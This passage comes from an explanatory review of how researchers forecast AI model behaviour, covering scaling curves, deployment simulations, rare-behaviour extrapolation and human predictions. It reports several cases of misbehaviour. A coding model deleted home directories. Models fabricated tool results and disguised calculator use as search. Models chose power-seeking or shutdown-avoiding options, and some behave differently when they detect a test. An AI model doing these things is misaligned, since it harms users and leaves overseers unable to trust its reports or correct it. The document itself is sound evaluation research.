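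The training data came from 13 language models that played under identical instructions. The forecaster then had to predict 91 agents that students had built for a competition. All 91 ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its cheaper Flash-Lite version, but they had different prompts, control programs and built-in rules. The method has four steps:

1. Write each decision as a row in a table, with the round, the offers so far, the publicly known payoffs and a numerical summary of the messages.
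2. Have a small language model, with one to two billion parameters, read the situation as if it had to make the decision. Throw away its answer and add its activations to the row.
3. Mark which agent made each decision.
4. Give a model built for tables up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 training agents, plus the new agent's decisions in its past games, and let it fill in the next one.

The main comparison was with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the decision directly from a prompt containing the current game and the same past games. With 16 past games, the table method gave an accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a rejected one 83.1% of the time in bargaining and 85.2% in negotiation, 6.1 and 6.7 percentage points above Gemini.

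How much the past games helped depended on the game. In bargaining, the best version of the method rose from 66.6% with no past games to 83.1% with 16. In negotiation, it already scored 80.8% with none, by drawing on how 13 other agents had behaved. Gemini scored lower even with 16 of the agent's own games. In the version that used Google's Gemma 2 2B as the small model, removing the mark that shows which agent made which decision lowered the score by 5.2 points in bargaining but only 0.9 in negotiation.

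Gemma's stated preference for accepting or rejecting predicted the agents' choices only 54.8% of the time in bargaining and 40.3% in negotiation, compared with 50% for guessing, but adding its activations to the table improved the forecasts by several points in both games. Gemma is much weaker than the Gemini models behind the students' agents, so a forecaster can get useful information about stronger agents from a weak model, at least when the choice is a simple yes or no and the payoffs are clear.

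Shapira and colleagues report R² for forecasts of the next offer's size. R² is a skill score for squared error, with the average offer as the baseline. With 16 past games, the table method's median R² in bargaining was about 0.68. Gemini's was −0.3, so its forecasts were worse than always predicting each agent's average offer. On a $10,000 split, adding Gemma's activations to the table cut the typical error from $552 to $473.

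The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct prompting, because Gemini was given none of the 3,000 decisions by other agents and the researchers had turned off its step-by-step thinking. In a small pilot with five agents per game, turning thinking on raised Gemini's bargaining score with 16 past games from 73.3% to 80.6%, still below the table method's 88.1% on the same cases. The two were level with eight past games, and Gemini was ahead in negotiation with no past games, 70.0% to 62.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also well behind current models, so the margin over direct prompting may be smaller today.

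### What past behavior leaves open

Even an unlimited record of an agent's behavior in one environment may not settle what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for an idealized agent in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model of the world. The paper assumes that this model is right about the effects of every action in the environment where the agent has been observed, and calls this assumption grounding. The observers know the payoffs and have seen what follows each action as often as they like, but can't see the internal model.

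These observers can work out which action the agent will prefer in the familiar environment. In a new one, they have to consider every internal model that fits the record, and those models may imply different actions. The paper calls the agent weakly predictable if the observers can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of those patients recover with B, and half recover with A. Now every patient takes a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

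The AI might not choose B, even though B seems the obvious forecast, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to B at this blood pressure. The AI's model could imply any recovery rate for them. If none of them would recover with B, its overall recovery rate is 40%, and if all of them would, the rate is 100%. The same reasoning gives a range from 20% to 80% for A. B's advantage over A in the AI's model could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that fit the record perfectly, one in which B cures 80% of patients and A cures 20%, and another in which B cures 40% and A cures 80%.

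If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the general bound for this case is simple. Let q be the share of past patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let g be the share of all past patients who had it and recovered with B, minus the same share for A. Then

g − (1 − q) ≤ advantage of B ≤ g + (1 − q).

In the example, q is 0.4 and g is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the range is −0.4 to 0.8. The observers can rule out A only if g is greater than 1 − q. With the same recovery rates among the familiar patients, more than two thirds of past patients would need to have had the new blood pressure. Even if B cured all of those patients and A cured none, more than half would need to have had it.

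More data from the same environment would not narrow the range, because the bound already assumes unlimited data. Watching the agent in several environments helps if some of them already include part of the change. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, the forecaster cannot rule anything out from the record, whatever it contains.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment may be slightly wrong, the lower limit for B's advantage in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a goal that merely resembles the payoff people observe, the range depends on how close the two are. If nothing connects them, the record again rules out nothing. That last case is worrying for safety because a developer may not know what goal training has produced. Real language models also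 don't always act to maximize a goal, and whether more capable ones act more coherently is a separate question.

These are limits on what a forecaster can know for certain, and a probability forecast can do better. The proof allows for every internal model that fits the record, including medically absurd ones. A forecaster who has seen how many similar AIs respond to similar changes could reasonably give B a 90% probability and be well calibrated. Shapira and colleagues' method relies on this kind of evidence when it predicts a new agent's behavior from that of 13 others.

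### Widening the record

In both the experiments and the theory, a forecaster can make up for a lack of general ability by learning from a record of the target's past runs, but only for situations like those in the record. A developer who wants forecasts for new situations should collect runs from a wider range of situations, not just more runs from the same ones.

Two other studies support this. Karvonen and colleagues tested the models they had trained on prompt edits on a new task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. The training data covered thousands of varied behaviors but no planted hints. Both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did substantially better than before the training. *Context–Answer Metamodels* trained forecasters of a model's activations on increasing numbers of prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts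 kept improving up to the largest number tested, and also improved on two sets of prompts from other sources.

A few dozen runs of a coding agent with full access to a disposable copy of a user's machine would probably be more useful to a forecaster than a thousand more tidying jobs in a protected sandbox. GPT-5.6 deleted people's home directories when it had full access to their machines, and a forecaster would learn little from sandboxed jobs about what an agent does with that access.

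## Predicting larger and newer models from smaller and older ones

Researchers have built forecasts from each of four things a developer has before training a new model: smaller models, an earlier version, that version's conversations with users, and the planned training data. The simplest forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and more elaborate methods have had trouble predicting more accurately.

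### Extrapolating from small training runs

Developers can forecast a large model's loss long before its training ends. Loss here means the average log score of the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, the total computation used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public use of this regularity. The company trained small models by the same methods, with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

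L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from it, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately.

Loss doesn't tell a user whether a model can write a working program, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on the programming problems of HumanEval. For a group of problems, the average of −ln(pass rate) approximately followed

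αC⁻ᵏ,

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose models with 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the final compute have typical pass rates (geometric means) of 4.3% and 13.7%. The average of −ln(pass rate) is then 3.15 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so ten times the compute divides it by 1.58. Three more divisions bring it to 0.50, which is a pass rate of 61%. Small errors grow along the way. If the second model had scored 12% instead of 13.7%, the forecast would have been 53%.

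OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute, and registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needs problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so it can't forecast a skill that the small models lack entirely.

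A trend can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better. A curve fitted to the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

### How an all-or-nothing score makes progress look sudden

Some skills seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers named these "emergent abilities" in 2022 and that many people took them as evidence against forecasting. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the way skills are scored causes many of the jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, progress looks sudden under accuracy or exact match but smooth under measures such as the log score.

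For example, suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's log loss per token, starting from 0.8 nats, and an answer is marked correct only if every token is right.

| Compute | One token right | All 10 tokens right | All 50 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 67% | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
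| 10,000 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 78% | 29% |

A researcher who tests the first three models on 200 questions with 50-token answers will almost certainly see three scores of zero. The last model then gets more than a quarter of the questions right. Yet −ln of the chance of a fully correct answer halves with each model, from 40 to 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, a pattern that is easy to extend from the first two values. Those values are hard to measure because correct answers are so rare. Even the third model needs about 22,000 attempts per correct answer. A method called PassUntil measures such small probabilities by repeated sampling, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that this makes a larger model's chance of solving each problem predictable from smaller models.

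But the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) looked at three text-writing tasks under several metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the jump.

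A smooth metric can also improve when the model hasn't become better at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better because that model is better calibrated, but neither model's answers depend on the question, so both have zero resolution. The paper concludes that emergent abilities appear when training loss passes a tipping point, and that using continuous metrics doesn't remove the tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this conclusion.

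### Jumps that depend on the random seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute some sudden jumps in capability to chance. They trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds (the starting numbers that make one training run differ from another), and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

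The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues graded each answer with a continuous measure, the log loss of its worst token, so they aren't an artifact of exact-match scoring.

They found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last layers to random values and continued its training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. A model three times as large consistently scored around 25% or better. These experiments reset part of a finished model, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden gains that depended on the random seed in models trained from scratch, with 14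 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

When some training runs learn a skill and others don't, a forecast needs to give both the chance that a run succeeds and its score if it does. If 30% of runs reach 90% accuracy and the rest reach 5%, the average is 30.5%, which is far from the result of any single run. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they will see only one of these two results.

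### How often the curves hold

Even with a sensible metric, performance may improve predictably on only a minority of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance on each changed as training loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

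The same task could also behave differently in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Some tasks looked irregular because the study tested too narrow a range of models. The reading test BoolQ, for example, showed no trend in one study because the models tested all had fairly similar losses. So the 39% figure applies to these tasks in one experimental setup and shouldn't be treated as a general success rate.

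Newer work finds that small models are more informative than their reputation suggests if researchers tune them properly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings (such as learning rate) at each size, they saw no curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Tiny models need this search because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

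Extending the curve much further was still unreliable. Curves fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because they had different values of c, the loss that more compute can't remove. This uncertainty can change which network design looks better. When the researchers compared two designs, one eventually overtook the other if each curve had its own c, but not if both shared the same c.

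These curves also assume that the training data stays the same, but a new release usually changes it. In post-training, developers then teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that post-training often brings out latent abilities and leaves large differences between models with similar compute. Whether an agent asks before deleting a file probably depends heavily on post-training, so compute alone is a poor predictor of it.

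### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's deployment simulation runs the finished model before its release instead of using these curves. The new model replies to real messages that users sent to the old one, and the forecast is the share of its replies that automatic graders flag. Williams and colleagues pick the messages at random from recent conversations. They also search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, before they finalize a grading prompt for each kind.

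The main study used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files. The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 categories of behavior, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 live conversations from March 2026. Eleven categories concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table shows rates for eight of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

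| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents facts its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hides uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misreports or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
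| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mentions being in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

In one case, made-up tool results became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

### A baseline that is hard to beat

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds are common. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's live rates.

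The direct comparison was also close. The simulation predicted better than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log score was no better (p = 0.66). Per 100,000 replies, the simulation scored 100 nats worse than that baseline on doubtful facts and 57 worse on calculator hacking, but 97 better on made-up tool results. The other 17 categories together changed the total by only 5 nats. Without the calculator-hacking miss, the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

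The forecasts and the baseline swapped places twice, but none of the differences between them is statistically significant. The forecasts that the researchers registered before the release did slightly worse than the baseline (p = 0.64). The blinded forecasts, which they made with an improved simulation after the release but before looking at the live results, did slightly better (p = 0.20). The researchers then noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of doubtful facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting the error put the baseline ahead again.

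The simulation beat the baseline, which forecasts no change, in 8 of the 11 categories whose live rate moved at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 whose rate moved less. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, since the first group includes only categories where the baseline was wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer also can't tell in advance which group a category will fall into.

The previous rate is a strong baseline partly because it comes from live use, so it already reflects the real software, the real users and the grader's usual errors, all of which a simulation has to reproduce. Williams and colleagues think their simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when the true rate barely changes. One possible remedy is to simulate both models and multiply the old model's live rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For hateful content, the simulated rate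 rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so this forecast would be 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or about 31. That is closer to the actual 39.0 than either the simulation or the previous rate.

The published figures are enough to do this calculation for nine content categories. The combined method would have scored about 10 nats per 100,000 replies worse than perfect forecasts of the observed rates, compared with 17 for the simulation alone and 20 for the previous rate. This is weak evidence, because the nine categories come from one release and the observed rates were already known, but the method would take little effort to test on the next release.

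Reusing the previous rate as a forecast can never predict a change, and there is no previous rate for a new kind of misbehavior. The usual alternative is a test made of difficult prompts. Across nine content categories and three releases, the live rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test. The simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's rates better in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

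### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that its rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

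The researchers looked for the cause by simulating GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations from its own release instead of older ones. The simulated rate was still far below the live one, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect their software for generating replies, which differed from the live system and which they have since replaced. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

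The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for forecasting its rate. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the automated search for new misbehavior found calculator hacking in simulated replies, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is only one behavior, and a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, the search of live conversations found no new misbehavior. The researchers designed that search to catch any misbehavior that occurs in at least 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming that it never misses a behavior with ten or more examples in the sample.

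### Agents, public data and tests that look like tests

An agent's environment is much harder to copy than a chat, because the agent reads files, runs commands and changes things as it works. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage being forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of similar tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then asked another model to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when GPT-5.4 lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when GPT-5.4 had them, while guessing would give 50%.

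A good forecast of agent behavior probably requires realistic sessions, but realism doesn't guarantee one. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones. This tests how closely the simulated environment matches the real one, but it doesn't show how well the method predicts a new model's behavior.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. An outside group could use them to spot large differences between models, but they would be of little use for predicting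 a modest change.

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that models rarely mistake the conversations for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a session was a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of sessions from every kind of traditional test and for 5.4% of live conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the live rate. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a forecast based on that test would be too optimistic.

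### Forecasting from the training data

A developer could save more time by forecasting a problem before training the model. Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench for this purpose. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Ten of the datasets each show an assistant misbehaving in one way. In one, an assistant giving real-estate advice keeps offering to take consequential actions that nobody requested. Another six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from real training collections, and most of these 16 have bad examples mixed in.

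To test whether a failure appeared, Chen and colleagues asked the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after the training. They counted a failure only if the model chose the bad option significantly more often afterward and the increase was larger than harmless training causes in the same model. The 426 questions used to test the forecasters combine the five most capable models with datasets that the forecasters had not seen in training. The table compares the researchers' formula with simpler methods. The middle column shows how often each method ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't.

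| Forecast | Ranked correctly | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every case | 50.0% | 0.172 |
| Open model, trained on past outcomes | 68.2% | 0.165 |
| How often this failure appeared in past training runs | 71.3% | 0.153 |
| The same, plus the model's rate before training | 73.6% | 0.148 |
| Formula that also uses two ratings of the dataset | 80.1% | 0.134 |

A simple baseline that forecasts each failure from its past frequency does well here too. It achieves half of the formula's improvement over the constant forecast, and it ranks cases better than any frontier model that Chen and colleagues asked directly. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. When the researchers compared only cases with the same failure, the baseline ranked them no better than chance, while the formula ranked them correctly about 79%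 of the time.

The formula is much weaker at telling models apart, because three of its four inputs are the same for every model and the fourth adds little. It mainly forecasts how dangerous a dataset is, which is useful for screening data but doesn't capture how a particular new model differs from others.

When Chen and colleagues showed three frontier forecasters what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data, the forecasters' rankings improved from 57–64% correct to 72–76%. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement. A developer could therefore learn a good deal from a single trial run on a small model.

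The benchmark's stronger models include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, which are well behind today's best. Every training run used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match its behavior in conversation. The researchers used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a real dataset, and models trained on the filtered data usually chose fewer bad options. But in long simulated conversations, they found no clear benefit over training on the unfiltered data.

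### Behaviors too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it doesn't appear, the developer can't tell whether the real rate is one in 10 million or zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how close each query comes to producing the failure.

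A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior. A query that has produced only safe replies so far may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. Small probabilities also add up over many queries, so if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one reply will show it.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to elicit the behavior, so Jones and colleagues forecast the probabilities for those. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. OpenAI used the same kind of curve for GPT-4's pass rate, with compute in place of the number of queries. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 exceeds a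 probability of 0.01% and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 2%.

The researchers tested this on 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and compared its forecasts with the results from the remaining queries. For the baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the whole sample after the same change of scale. The table shows the geometric average of the factor by which each forecast was wrong.

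| What they forecast | Curve through the ten highest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20 | 300 |

A forecast with a 50-fold error can still be useful, because these figures mostly concern the chance that the model writes one exact sentence, which can be tiny. For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The curve's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and low forecasts give false reassurance. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained a key piece of information. The typical error fell to a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would have more than a 50% chance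 of producing such a reply.

They also tested whether different instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 5 percentage points for the curve and 12 for the bell curve. A forecast is most needed when no instruction in the small sample has pushed the probability above 50%. In those cases the curve's advantage was much smaller, with errors of 14 points for the curve and 18 for the bell curve.

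The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. This assumption can fail because attackers change their approach when a query fails, and users find new purposes for a more capable model. The study's largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

For a coding agent, each query would be a folder and a request. Measuring a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted deletion takes thousands of runs on a single folder. To save effort, Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest. A developer could run every folder a few dozen times, then spend the remaining runs on the few where the agent came closest to deleting something.

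## How well people predict what models will do

Most people who decide which tasks to give an AI model guess from the few things they have seen it do, without a simulated deployment or a fitted curve. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this guess the human generalization function. It takes one question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief that the model will get the second question right.

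### One answer and what people conclude from it

People recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, which covered school and professional subjects as well as reasoning puzzles. The finished dataset has 18,972 examples.

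Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and mostly asked about those. On 492 test pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time. By BERT's estimates, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of random pairs) than after a right one (32%).

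Judging from one correct answer that similar questions will also be answered correctly is reasonable with a person, but it can fail with a model. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three people held after a series of swaps in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical problem. Respondents who saw a correct answer to the first problem became more confident that the model would solve the second.

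Wrong predictions about what a model can do can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might trust the weaker model only with arithmetic and the stronger one with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the stronger model gets a third of its work wrong, while the weaker one gets none wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models where one can do everything the other can, some choice of tasks produces this kind of reversal, unless the better model never fails or the weaker one never succeeds.

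### Whether costly mistakes favor weaker models

To test this on real models, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models on 500 sampled pairs. If b is the belief that the model will be right, the score is b when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, divided by the highest possible total. The weight α is how much worse a mistake is than a missed opportunity. A user who wants 99% confidence before relying on the model has an α of 99. The table shows three of the models and includes a log loss that uses the same weights.

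| Model | Score at 50% (higher is better) | Score at 99% | Log loss at 50% (lower is better) | Log loss at 95% | Log loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 | 0.788 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 | 0.701 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 | 0.588 | 0.917 | 0.977 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when errors matter a lot, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because people become too confident in it.

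The evidence for this is weaker than the theory. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions, where b is people's estimated belief that the model will answer correctly. All eight models score 0.38 or 0.39, which means this belief averaged a little over 60% on questions the models got wrong. For GPT-4, this average is only a percentage point or two higher than for the others, probably because people saw it give more correct answers. Under the log loss, GPT-4 is still the best model at 95%.

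The score also isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who said 0% to every question would score close to 1 at the 99% setting, so that column mostly measures how low people's beliefs are. The column doesn't describe a cautious user's decisions either. If beliefs average about 60%, a user who requires 99% confidence will hand very few questions to any model.

A smaller test in the same paper bears more directly on resolution. Respondents predicted how people and language models would answer school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. People were right more often when respondents were more confident in them, but this relation was less clear for language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, but an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), is consistent with this result. Its participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing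 evidence that they weren't.

Later work raises doubts about how well people's stated plans for using AI match their actual use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants used it for that. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. A survey of stated beliefs may therefore miss many of the tasks that models receive.

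### A public game about GPT-4

In the online game *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked players for the probability that GPT-4 would solve each of a series of tasks, such as naming the capital of France or finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, and graded their answers with the log score. The game's results page lists players' average loss on each of 28 tasks. The mean of those losses is 2.02 bits, about twice what a player would get by always answering 50%. Players did better than that baseline on only two tasks, the capital of France and a calculus problem.

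At least half of that loss is miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster can't average more than 1 bit on yes-or-no questions, where the entropy is at most 1 bit. But we can't tell from the averages how well the players distinguished tasks where the answer was yes from tasks where it was no. Players who were 99.9% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time would have averaged about 2 bits, and so would players who tossed a coin for each answer and claimed to be 93% sure. Replacing 99.9% with 80% would cut the first group's loss to 0.72 bits, but no change to the second group's stated confidence would give their forecasts any resolution, because their answers were random.

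The same page gives one player's loss on each task, which averages 1.78 bits. This player was virtually certain 13 times and right 10 of those times. Giving 77% confidence in those 13 answers instead would have lowered the average to 1.07 bits, still slightly worse than always saying 50%. On the other 15 tasks, the player gave the correct outcome more than 50% only five times. So overconfidence caused most of the excess loss, but this player also had little ability to tell which tasks GPT-4 could do.

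The tasks were probably harder to predict than ordinary requests, since Carlini invites visitors to submit questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses. They also test GPT-4 as it was at launch in 2023.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

People who follow the field have predicted scores on established tests much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the best results AI systems had achieved by the end of 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people, made around the end of 2024. Nearly three quarters of the forecasters reported professional or academic experience in AI.

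| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Most of that advantage comes from Cybench and OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was only two points closer than no change. The scenario *AI 2027* did worse on the same benchmark. It forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

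The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that later forecasts were generally higher. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, which was still a year away.

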